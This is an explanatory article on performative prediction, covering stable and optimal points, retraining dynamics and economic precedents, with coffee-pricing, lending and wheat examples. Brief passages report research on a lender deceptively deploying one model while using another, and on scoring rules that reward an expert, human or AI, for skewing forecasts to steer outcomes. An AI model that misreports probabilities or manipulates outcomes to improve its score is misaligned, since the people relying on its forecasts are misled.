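# Performative prediction and optimisation when an economic agent moves its own market

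## How can an agent's decisions change the market it has modelled?

Performative prediction is a branch of machine-learning theory that studies predictions that change the outcome they predict, either directly or through decisions based on them. This causal influence is called performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence that performs an action, such as "I apologise". Economists knew the problem long before it had this name. When a shop, a bank or a trading firm acts on an estimate of how its market behaves, the action changes the purchases, repayments or prices that the firm had estimated.

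Take a shop that has sold coffee beans at 10 euros a bag for a year. Each bag costs the seller 4 euros, and sales have averaged 100 bags a week. The seller fits a model of demand to these records, and the fit is good: it tracks the rush before Christmas and the slack weeks of August. Now the seller works out what a price of 15 would bring. At 100 bags a week, profit would rise from 600 euros to 1,100. The price goes up, sales fall to 50 bags, and profit comes to 550, which is less than before. (The figures are an illustration, in which each extra euro on the price costs ten bags a week.)

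The fit described the past year accurately. But the price never changed that year, so the records contained no information about how customers respond to a new price, and the seller's calculation kept demand at its old level while the price varied. The seller used a frozen-market objective, which holds demand, repayment or prices at their observed values while the agent's own decision changes.

A recession could also have reduced the shop's sales by 50 bags with the price still at 10. The two declines might look identical on the sales chart, but putting the price back to 10 would bring customers back only if the higher price had driven them away. Machine-learning researchers have long studied data that drift over time for any reason, under the name "concept drift". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020 and founded the field, narrowed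 the subject to drift caused by the model that the agent itself has deployed, or put into use. Its framework leaves out recessions, but a seller who raises the price in the month a recession begins cannot tell from the sales record alone how much of the decline is due to each.

### Loss, risk and the distribution map

A loss measures how badly a model or a decision does on one observation, so lower is better. For a sales forecast, it might be the squared gap between forecast and actual sales. The coffee seller wants profit, so the natural loss is minus the profit, and a week with a profit of 600 euros has a loss of −600. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over a probability distribution, here over all the weeks that might occur, weighted by how likely each one is.

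Let θ denote whatever the agent chooses, such as the coefficients of a forecasting model or, for the shop, the price. In ordinary machine learning, one fixed distribution generates the data, and the agent looks for the θ with the lowest risk on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that results when the agent deploys θ. For the shop, D(10) is the distribution of weekly sales at a price of 10, with an average of 100 bags, and D(15) is the distribution at a price of 15, with an average of 50. The agent generally does not know the map, which also covers prices the shop has never charged. Perdomo and colleagues point out that D(θ) is what causal inference calls an interventional distribution. It describes what follows when the agent sets θ, which can differ from what happened to accompany θ in old records.

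Two choices now enter every evaluation, the one under judgement and the one that produced the data. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the expected loss of θ on the data that deploying φ produces. For the coffee seller it takes these values:

| Price under judgement | On sales made at 10, D(10) | On sales made at 15, D(15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −600 | −300 |
| 15 | −1,100 | −550 |

The hoped-for profit of 1,100 was Risk(15, D(10)) with its sign reversed. The seller's actual profit depends on the entries where both prices agree, which are −600 for a price of 10 and −550 for a price of 15. These entries are values of the performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), the expected loss of θ on the data that θ itself produces. Within either column, 15 has the lower risk, but 10 has the lower performative risk. If these were the only two prices available, 15 would be performatively stable (no other price has a lower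 risk on the data that 15 produces) and 10 would be performatively optimal.

All this assumes that deploying the same model on two different dates produces the same distribution or, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. Sales may still vary from week to week, but a week at 15 euros must have the same distribution of sales after a year at 10 as after a year at 20. This excludes customers who stocked up before the increase, or who found another roaster and stayed there. The assumption is demanding for a shop, but it is a fair approximation where people respond within days and the seller waits before counting sales. Where the response builds up over months, researchers use extended versions in which the distribution also depends on the market's history.

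### Who moves the market, and in which direction

Some decisions don't move the market. A wheat farmer who sells 50 tonnes receives the day's price and does not change it. Economists call such a seller or trader a price taker. The distribution of market prices is the same whatever price takers decide, so the frozen-market objective is correct for them. A price maker trades enough to move the price. For example, a pension fund that sells a large block of shares drives their price down while it is still selling. The price change caused by a trader's own orders is called its price impact. *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) models large traders for whom the price depends both on how much they hold, a permanent impact, and on how fast their holdings change, a temporary one. The same fund can be a price maker in one trade and a price taker in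 another, such as a sale of a hundred shares.

Many price takers can also move a price together if they act on the same forecast. Suppose a ministry of agriculture predicts a high wheat price for next year. Thousands of farmers plant more, and the large harvest drives the price down, so the prediction is self-negating. A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes repayment harder and default more likely. ZEW's *Predicting the Future* observes that a recession forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-negating, depending on how governments respond.

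### From Morgenstern's doubt to Lucas's critique

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought in 1928 that this feedback ruled out economic forecasting altogether. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, summarise his argument that a forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome, and so undermines its own basis. Astronomers do not have this problem, because announcing an eclipse does not affect it.

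Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year, writing about election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which nobody else hears, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction can come true even though people react to it. Suppose the wheat ministry can publish any forecast P from 0 to 400, and that the price after farmers respond is R(P) = 300 − 0.5P. If the ministry stays silent, farmers go by last year's price of 120 and the new price is 240, so a private forecast of 240 would be right. If the ministry published that forecast, farmers would plant more and the price would be 180. Publishing 180 instead would lead to a price of 210.

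At least one forecast will remain correct after it is published if the price always stays between 0 and 400 and R, which gives the price that results from each published forecast, is continuous. Continuity means that a small change in the forecast never makes the price jump.

1. Consider the gap R(P) − P between the resulting price and the forecast.
2. At the lowest forecast, 0, the gap cannot be negative, because no price is below 0. Here it is 300.
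3. At the highest forecast, 400, the gap cannot be positive, because no price is above 400. Here it is −300.
4. A continuous quantity that goes from positive to negative passes through zero on the way. At that forecast the price equals the prediction.

In the example this happens when the forecast is 200, because farmers who believe it plant just enough to make it true. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many quantities at once.

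So Morgenstern was wrong to think correct public forecasts impossible in principle. But the theorem shows only that such a forecast exists and gives no method for finding it, which limits its practical use. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster must know every equation in the model and how far suppliers will believe the announcement, because a half-believed forecast has a different fixed point. He also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild in which the price of a crop adjusts over time. Under suitable stability conditions, the price settles down if the published forecast is exactly right but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is off.

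The assumption of continuity may also fail. Suppose many farmers switch to wheat once the forecast reaches 220, so that the price is 259 after any lower forecast and 180 after any forecast of 220 or more. Then no forecast comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics, including Henshel, who conclude for this reason that the theorem hardly ever applies to real societies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even without such a jump, in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. A forecaster who wants small errors may also prefer to be systematically wrong. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), forecasts that guide policy are generally biased, by an amount that depends on how strong and how volatile the policymaker's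 reaction is.

John Muth nonetheless built on the 1954 proofs in his theory of rational expectations (1961), which holds that firms' expectations tend to agree with the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Modigliani and Simon were both critical of it. In 1976 Robert Lucas used the theory to criticise how governments evaluated policy. Economists of the time fitted equations for consumption, investment and wages to past data, then used them to predict a proposed policy's effects. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the fitted coefficients reflect decisions people made with the old policy in mind, so the coefficients change when people decide differently under a new policy. He therefore wrote the coefficients as a function of the policy instead of treating them as constants, as was standard.

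Lucas's example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment shows how much firms' expectations can change a policy's effect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected each one to be permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants firms to expect the credit to lapse, so that they buy equipment sooner. Lucas used a simple investment model with a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year. In this model, a frequent but very short-lived credit moved investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. When the credit was absent for an average of five years and present for an average of one, the factor was about 4.5, though Lucas expected a better treatment of delays to lower it somewhat.

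Lucas argued that the models' success at short-term forecasting, which he did not dispute, had no bearing on policy evaluation. The coffee seller has the same problem, because a model that worked for a year at 10 euros was no guide to what would happen at 15. The critique still has force, and *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) acknowledges it as a limit on its own method. The paper also cites a partial defence by Leeper, Sims and Zha, who argue that the public will take a long time to notice a change in policy if it is modest enough. That defence suits a central bank better than a shop, because a shop's customers see the new price on the shelf.

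### What the machine-learning version adds

Little of this reached statistics or machine learning, where the standard theory continued to assume that models could not affect the source of their data. The 2020 formulation keeps that theory's notion of risk and changes only the distribution, replacing a fixed one with D(θ).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe three ways the result differs from earlier ones in economics. In the 1954 argument, the forecaster could predict perfectly in private. A machine-learning model comes from a limited class, such as all weighted sums of an applicant's income and debts, and even the best model in the class will misjudge many borrowers. A model that fits the data it has caused may therefore have a higher loss than another model would have on the data that other model would cause. People's responses can also change the features, the facts about each person that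 go into the model, whereas the economists looked only at the outcome. For example, applicants who learn that a bank counts late payments may change their payment habits before they apply. Finally, the ministry publishes one number for the whole economy, while the bank gives each applicant a separate score, and any change in its loan book is the sum of individual reactions to those scores.

The newer tools also answer the question of 1954. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learner can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, within a small error. The proof assumes only that outcomes are bounded. Outcomes need not vary continuously with the forecast, because the forecaster may choose the forecast at random. For example, no single forecast comes true for the farmers who switch at 220. But if the ministry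 tosses a coin each year to announce either 219 or 220, the average forecast is 219.5, and so is the average price, halfway between 259 and 180.

Accuracy of this kind may be of very little use. The ministry with the coin is wrong by 40 every year, even though it is right on average. Perdomo shows that predictions can pass far stricter versions of the test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and can even have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

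## How does a performatively stable point differ from a performatively optimal one?

The ministry with the coin shows that a forecaster can match the outcomes its forecasts cause and still have a large loss. Performative prediction therefore has two definitions of a good choice. A choice θₛ is performatively stable if no alternative has a lower risk on the data that θₛ has produced:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ.

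A choice θₒ is performatively optimal if no alternative would have a lower risk on the data that the alternative itself would produce:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

The right-hand sides differ only in the distribution. To test for stability, the agent keeps the distribution induced by θₛ and varies only the choice being evaluated, as a frozen-market objective does. To test for optimality, the agent also lets the distribution change with each alternative. The second inequality covers every θ, including any stable one, so an optimal point never has higher performative risk than a stable point.

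In the coffee seller's table, the test for stability stays within one column, and the test for optimality compares the entries on the diagonal.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple test for stability: collect data while the model is in use, find the model with the lowest risk on those data, and see whether the deployed one does as well. Apart from sampling error, this test is conclusive. The seller who charges 15 euros can do it with last month's records. But to know whether 15 is optimal, the seller would need the average sales at 11, 12 and 13 euros, prices the shop has never charged. The seller can rule out 15 if an earlier price earned more, but can't confirm that it is optimal without some assumption about the untried prices. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, call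 the missing step counterfactual extrapolation: working out how the data would change under a θ that nobody has deployed.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears their own ideas repeated and has no evidence of how those ideas would fare elsewhere.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells the example as a loan. Each applicant has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, which might stand for a good or a poor credit record. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The bank predicts that the probability of repayment is 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The parameter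 μ is the effect the credit record would have anyway, and ε is the strength of the bank's own influence. Both are positive, and together they are less than 1/2, which keeps the actual probability between 0 and 1. A positive ε makes forecasts partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because applicants with better forecasts get cheaper loans. The loss is the squared difference between Y and the predicted probability.

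Suppose the bank has deployed a model φ. The probability of repayment is then 1/2 + mX, where m = μ + εφ. The expected squared loss of any probability forecast has two parts. One is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, which is (θ − m)² because X² is always 1. The other is the variance of the outcome, which remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability. For an event with probability p the variance is p(1 − p), which here equals 1/4 − m². So

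Risk(θ, D(φ)) = (θ − m)² + 1/4 − m², with m = μ + εφ.

We find the stable point by holding φ fixed and choosing the best θ. The variance does not depend on θ, so the best choice is θ = μ + εφ, which makes the gap zero. The model is stable if this best choice is the one already deployed, so that φ = θ. Then θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimum, set φ equal to θ before minimising. The performative risk becomes

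PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Its slope, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). This is a minimum because ε is below 1/2.

Now let μ and ε both be 0.2. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and the optimal model has θ = 0.333.

| Model under judgement | On data produced by 0.25 | On data produced by 0.333 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.1875 | 0.1792 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

The pattern is the same as for coffee. The stable model has the lower risk on either set of data, but the optimal model has the lower performative risk, 0.1833 against 0.1875, a reduction of only about 2 per cent.

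The smallest number in the table, 0.1792, is off the diagonal, so the bank could reach it only if applicants responded to one model while the bank decided with another. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study this kind of deception, in which an institution publishes one model and privately uses another. They prove that it can give the institution a lower risk than the performative optimum.

### Calibration at each point

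A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 75 per cent happen 75 per cent of the time. The stable bank is calibrated, and for applicants with X = 1 it predicts a 75 per cent chance of repayment and 75 per cent repay. The optimal bank predicts 83.3 per cent for the same applicants, but only 76.7 per cent repay. For applicants with X = −1 its prediction is too low, at 16.7 per cent when 23.3 per cent repay.

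The optimal bank's forecast is worse calibrated but has the lower loss because it makes borrowers easier to predict. Its squared error adds 0.0044 to the risk, but its exaggeration also pushes applicants towards the extremes, where outcomes are less random, and this lowers the variance from 0.1875 to 0.1789.

An analyst who checked the optimal bank's records would find the miscalibration and recommend refitting the model. On those records the best value of θ is 0.267, with an apparent risk of 0.1789. Once the bank deployed that value and borrowers responded, the risk would be 0.1860, higher than before the refit.

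The link between calibration and stability also holds beyond the coin example. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo proves that a predictor is stable relative to a set of rival models if it is multicalibrated with respect to them. Multicalibration is stricter than calibration because it requires the predictor's errors to average out even when weighted by the rivals' predictions. An agent that keeps correcting its calibration should expect to reach a stable point rather than an optimal one. But a stable agent may be miscalibrated if it can choose only from a narrow class of models. Suppose a regulator capped θ at 0.2. A bank at the cap would be stable, since every permitted alternative does worse on its data, but it would predict 0.70 for applicants who repay with probability 0.74.

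Switching from squared loss to another strictly proper scoring rule would not always remove the temptation to exaggerate. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert, human or AI, who wants the best expected score does best by reporting their true probabilities, provided the report has no influence on the outcome. Squared loss and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every such rule there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which another forecast scores better. These situations are not rare, because if the response of outcomes to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability one no forecast short of complete certainty is both self-consistent and the best-scoring.

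They also bound the gap between the forecast and the true probability. For squared loss and a yes-or-no outcome, the bound is the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 1/2. The gap in the optimal bank's forecast equals this bound, 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common. With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the expert's influence can construct a scoring rule that makes the expert's best report as close to honest as desired, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules for two outcomes that avoids the problem.

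Several self-consistent forecasts can exist at once. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true if published, so all three are stable. The expected squared loss of each equals the variance of the outcome, which is 0.09 at 10 and 90 per cent and 0.24 at 60. Among these three, the loss is therefore equally low at 10 and 90 per cent, although the bank will probably survive in the first case and probably fail in the second. Accuracy cannot settle whether a forecaster should be choosing between such outcomes at all, because that is a question about the objective.

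### Learning and steering

Start from a deployed model φ and consider replacing it with θ. Add Risk(θ, D(φ)) to the performative risk of θ and subtract it again:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who introduce this split, call reducing the first term "learning", since the agent fits the current data better. The bracketed term is the change in the risk of θ when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ), and an agent that reduces it is "steering". The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates two effects that a single profit figure combines.

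When the coffee seller raised the price from 10 to 15 euros, learning lowered the risk from −600 to −1,100, a predicted gain of 500 euros a week. Steering then raised the risk to −550, a loss of 550 euros a week, because customers left. The seller had not intended to steer them. These amounts depend on the starting point. If the seller goes back from 15 to 10 euros, learning raises the risk by 250 and steering lowers it by 300.

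At a stable point, learning from the current data cannot reduce the risk further, because no alternative has a lower risk on that data. Any improvement must come from steering, which changes the data. If the bank moves from 0.25 to 0.333, its risk on the existing data rises by 0.0069, but the resulting change in borrowers lowers the risk by 0.0111.

The same split applies to small changes in θ. Cyffers and colleagues show that, when the distribution map moves the data smoothly, the gradient of the performative risk (its slope in each direction) is the sum of the ordinary gradient on current data and a second term for the movement of the data. For the bank, these two terms are 2(θ − μ − εθ) and −2εθ. At the stable point the first is zero and the second is −0.1, so a slightly higher θ would reduce the risk. At the optimum they are +0.133 and −0.133, which cancel. An analyst who computes only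 the ordinary gradient will stop at the stable point, 0.25.

### Leaders and followers

The Stackelberg game is a much older economic model of an agent that anticipates the response to its own decision. A leader acts first, and followers choose their best reply. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the leader's action as θ and the followers' reply as D(θ).

Suppose two firms bottle water from neighbouring springs and have no production costs. If they bottle a and b thousand crates, the price of a crate is 12 − a − b euros. A firm that takes its neighbour's output b as given maximises its profit by bottling (12 − b)/2 thousand crates. If both firms do this, they each bottle 4 thousand crates, the price is 4 euros, and each earns 16,000 euros. Now let the first firm commit to its output before the neighbour chooses. It knows that the neighbour will bottle (12 − a)/2 thousand crates, so its profit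 will be a(12 − a)/2 thousand euros, which is highest at a = 6. The neighbour then bottles only 3 thousand crates, the price falls to 3 euros, and the first firm earns 18,000 euros.

The first firm's stable point is an output of 4, and its optimum is 6. At 4, the firm has no reason to change its output as long as it treats the neighbour's output as fixed. At 6, the same assumption gives it a reason to cut, because producing 4.5 while the neighbour stays at 3 would appear to earn 20,250. But the neighbour would respond to a cut by bottling more, so the firm earns its 18,000 only by ignoring that calculation.

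In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. When both firms choose at once, each produces 4 in equilibrium, which corresponds to the stable point. Kehrenberg and colleagues instead use "Nash equilibrium" for the leader's outcome, and so for performative optimality. That is correct only if the follower's strategy is a rule for replying to every output the leader might choose, rather than a single quantity.

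When a bank publishes a credit model and applicants change their habits to suit it, they are playing a Stackelberg game, with the bank as leader and the applicants as followers. Perdomo and colleagues show that the bank's best strategy in this game, the Stackelberg equilibrium, is the performative optimum. To achieve it, the bank must know how applicants will respond and must keep its model in place once they have.

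### When the points coincide and how far apart they can be

If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the two definitions are identical and the agent faces an ordinary machine learning problem. The wheat farmer who takes the day's price is in this situation.

The stable and optimal points can also coincide when the forecast does move the data. In the wheat example, a ministry forecast of P leads to an average price of 300 − 0.5P. If the weather adds an error whose variance doesn't depend on the forecast, the expected squared loss is that variance plus the squared gap between the forecast and the average price. The loss is lowest when the gap is zero, which happens at a forecast of 200, so 200 is both stable and optimal. The bank's case is different because its forecast also changes the variance.

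When the problem is smooth and θ is not at the edge of its allowed range, a stable point can be optimal only if the steering slope there is zero. In the coin example with a positive μ, this requires ε = 0. Under certain conditions on the loss, stable and optimal points may still lie close together if the influence is weak.

In general, neither property implies the other, and a problem may have an optimum but no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that one can read as a traffic forecast. If the published chance of a jam on a bridge is at least one half, drivers stay away and there is no jam. If it is lower, they all come and there is one. No forecast is stable, because the best forecast for the resulting data is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. But a forecast of one half is optimal, because its squared loss of 0.25 is lower than that of any other forecast.

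A stable point may even be the worst choice. Miller and colleagues prove this with an example that, with suitable numbers, fits a bus operator. Let θ be the share of a full timetable that the operator runs, from 0 to 1, at a cost of θ²/2. Passengers rely more on buses that come often, so revenue per unit of service is 0.8θ. Profit is therefore 0.8θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.3θ², which reaches its maximum of 0.3 when the operator runs the full timetable.

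The operator's accountant, however, treats the current takings of 0.8 per unit as fixed and calculates that the best service level is 0.8, with a profit of 0.32. When the operator cuts service to that level, some passengers stop taking the bus and profit falls to 0.192. Takings are now 0.64 per unit, so the accountant calculates a new best level of 0.64 and predicts a profit of 0.205. Each cut appears to raise profit when judged by the latest takings, but actually lowers it. The only stable point is a service level of zero, where the operator earns nothing, the lowest profit of any timetable.

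## When does repeated retraining settle, and how good is the result?

The bus operator's accountant fitted the timetable to the latest takings, watched the takings change, and fitted it again. Many firms do the same with their models. When forecasts start to miss, they refit to recent data without asking what caused the drift. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version called repeated risk minimisation, in which the agent measures the risk on each new distribution exactly, as if every deployment brought unlimited data. It starts from some θ₀ and repeats one step:

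θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

A stable point is a choice that this step leaves unchanged. Repeated gradient descent is a cheaper variant. The agent computes the slope of the risk at the deployed model and moves a little way downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (slope of Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) at θ = θₜ).

Here η is the step size. A step that would leave the permitted range ends at the nearest permitted point. The slope here omits the steering part of the gradient.

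In the coin example with μ and ε both 0.2, the best fit to data produced by φ is 0.2 + 0.2φ. A bank that starts with θ = 0, and so gives every applicant a 50 per cent chance of repaying, moves as follows:

| Updates so far | θ, minimising the risk each time | Distance from 0.25 | θ, gradient descent with η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
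| 3 | 0.248 | 0.002 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.2496 | 0.0004 | 0.2176 |

Each full refit reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of its previous value, and each gradient step reduces it to three fifths. Both methods therefore converge to the stable point rather than the optimum at 0.333.

### Three constants and a threshold

Whether retraining settles in general depends on three constants.

The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2 as θ changes, so moving θ a distance r away from the minimum raises the loss by at least γr²/2. When γ is large, a small change in the data cannot move the best θ very far.

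Smoothness, β, limits how much the data can tilt the loss. If an observation moves by one unit while θ stays fixed, the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β. (Perdomo and colleagues put the same limit on how fast the slope changes with θ, but the argument below doesn't need it.)

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes. If two distributions are heaps of soil, the earth mover's distance between them is the least average distance the soil must travel to turn one heap into the other. A map is ε-sensitive if the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is always at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. If each extra euro on the price of coffee cuts every week's sales by ten bags, ε is 10 bags per euro.

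Counting sales in hundreds of bags would turn that 10 into 0.1, so the size of ε means little on its own. The number that matters is εβ/γ, in which the units cancel. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any starting model. To see why, we compare two deployed models, φ and φ′, and write G(φ) for the best model on the data that φ produces.

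1. The distributions D(φ) and D(φ′) are at most ε‖φ − φ′‖ apart, where ‖φ − φ′‖ is the distance between the two models.
2. So at any given θ, the slope of the risk on D(φ) differs from the slope on D(φ′) by at most βε‖φ − φ′‖.
3. At G(φ′) the slope on D(φ′) is zero, because G(φ′) is the minimum there. The slope on D(φ) at the same point is therefore at most βε‖φ − φ′‖. (At the edge of the permitted range the slope may not be zero, but an inequality does the same work.)
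4. By strong convexity, the slope on D(φ) grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its own minimum, G(φ). At G(φ′) it is therefore at least γ‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖.
5. Together these give ‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖φ − φ′‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. There can't be two stable points, because retraining would leave both unchanged and so couldn't bring them closer. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the successive changes also shrink fast enough for the sequence of models to converge. For the bank, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ is 0.2, the factor in the table.

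The theorem also bounds how fast retraining converges. Five refits are enough to guarantee a thousandfold cut in the distance to the stable point when the ratio is 0.2, but guaranteeing the same cut at a ratio of 0.9 takes 66 refits, or more than sixteen years for a bank that refits every quarter.

For gradient descent, Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only under a stricter condition. Even with tiny steps, their proof requires ε below γ/(β + γ), which is half of γ/β when β equals γ. They did not know whether gradient descent actually needs this stricter condition. The gap seems to have come from the proof, because later work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues established convergence for stochastic gradient descent all the way up to γ/β, according to Farina and Perdomo (2026) in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*.

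Limited data are a more practical worry. The original guarantee for finite samples requires ε below half of γ/β and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of measurements per person. For a lender who records ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample size by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. This is a worst-case requirement, and a real lender may need far less data.

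### Retraining that never settles

The wheat ministry of 1954 was also retraining. Its forecasts of 240, 180 and 210 each equalled the price that the previous forecast had caused, and the next ones, 195 and 202.5, approach 200. With squared loss for a single number, β equals γ, so the threshold is 1. Farmers in that example moved the price by 0.5 for each unit of forecast, which is below the threshold. If they had moved it by 1.5, making the price 300 − 1.5P, a forecast of 120 would still be a stable point because it would come true. But retraining from any other forecast would move away from it. A ministry that began at 130 would go to 105, then 142.5, 86.25 and 170.6, with the swings growing until they reached the limits of the market.

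Weak influence doesn't guarantee convergence if the loss is not strongly convex. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses the loss zθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and z is normally distributed with mean a₁θ + a₀. Here θ can represent a trader's position, from one lot sold short to one lot bought, and z the amount by which the price later falls. The trader's own buying raises the purchase price, so the price has further to fall and a₁ is positive. Let a₁ be 1 and a₀ be 0.4, with little noise.

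A trader who has bought a full lot (θ = +1) sees the price fall by 1.4 on average. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum on those data is at one end of the range, θ = −1. The trader then sells short, the price rises by 0.6 on average, and the best position becomes +1. Repeated retraining makes the trader alternate between these two positions forever, losing 1.4 in one round and 0.6 in the next, while staying out of the market would lose nothing.

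There is a stable point at −a₀/a₁ = −0.4, where the average fall is zero and every position does equally well. But a trader who started there would leave at once, because sampling noise would make the measured average slightly positive or negative, and the refit would then pick an extreme. The optimum is −0.2, half the stable value, with an average gain of 0.04. Gradient descent works better than refitting. With a step size of 0.5, it moves from 1 to 0.3, −0.05 and −0.225, and approaches −0.4, though Izzo and colleagues point out that this is still not the optimum.

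Perdomo and colleagues prove that, however small ε is, retraining can oscillate with a linear loss of this kind or with a loss that has a kink and so is not smooth. For a smooth loss that is convex but not strongly convex, they add a quadratic penalty to supply the missing curvature. If the trader adds θ² to the loss, retraining from θ = 1 gives −0.7, 0.15 and −0.275 and settles at −0.133. The trader's average gain there is 0.036, close to the best possible. This is partly luck, because the penalty discourages large positions, just as the trader's effect on the price should. In general, Perdomo and colleagues show only that, on a bounded range and with a suitable penalty, the excess risk shrinks towards zero as ε does.

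### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on credit scoring. They used ten facts about each of 18,357 borrowers from a public Kaggle dataset, chosen so that 45 per cent had defaulted. The lender predicts default by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the facts into a probability. A quadratic penalty added to the loss makes it strongly convex.

The borrowers are real, but a formula calculates their responses. Each borrower can change three figures: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. The formula assumes that borrowers want a low predicted risk but face a penalty proportional to the square of the change, divided by ε. The best response is to change each figure by −ε times the weight the lender puts on it, so ε is also the sensitivity of the map. At ε = 0.01, a weight of 1 moves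 a figure by 0.01 standard deviations. At ε = 80, a weight of only 0.01 moves it by 0.8 standard deviations. These changes do not affect whether the borrower defaults.

In this set-up γ is 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the threshold for ε is at most 0.027. Only one of the tested levels, 0.01, was below it. Repeated risk minimisation converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Gradient descent showed the same pattern more slowly, converging at small values of ε even though none of the tested levels met its theoretical condition. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and retraining may still settle for a lender who doesn't meet them. A smaller version with two facts per borrower made it possible to map the performative risk itself. Retraining ended close to the optimum when influence was weak and oscillated when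 it was strong.

This is fair evidence about the algorithm but much weaker evidence about lending, because the simulated borrowers respond immediately and in exact proportion to the weights, and a harsher score never makes anyone more likely to default.

### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions set out below, every stable point θₛ and every optimum θₒ satisfy

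‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The new constant, L_z, is the fastest rate at which the loss itself changes as an observation moves, with θ held fixed. The split between learning and steering gives a short proof. Let d be the distance between θₛ and θₒ, and suppose the agent switches from θₛ to θₒ. On the existing data, the switch raises the risk by at least γd²/2, because θₛ minimises the risk on those data and the loss is strongly convex. The data then move by at most εd, which can lower the risk by at most L_zεd. Since θₒ has the lower performative risk, this decrease must be at least as large as the increase, so d is at most 2L_zε/γ.

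The bound requires strong convexity and a finite L_z. Squared loss has no finite L_z if the data or the forecasts can grow without limit. The bound does not require ε to be below γ/β, so it also covers stable points that retraining would never reach.

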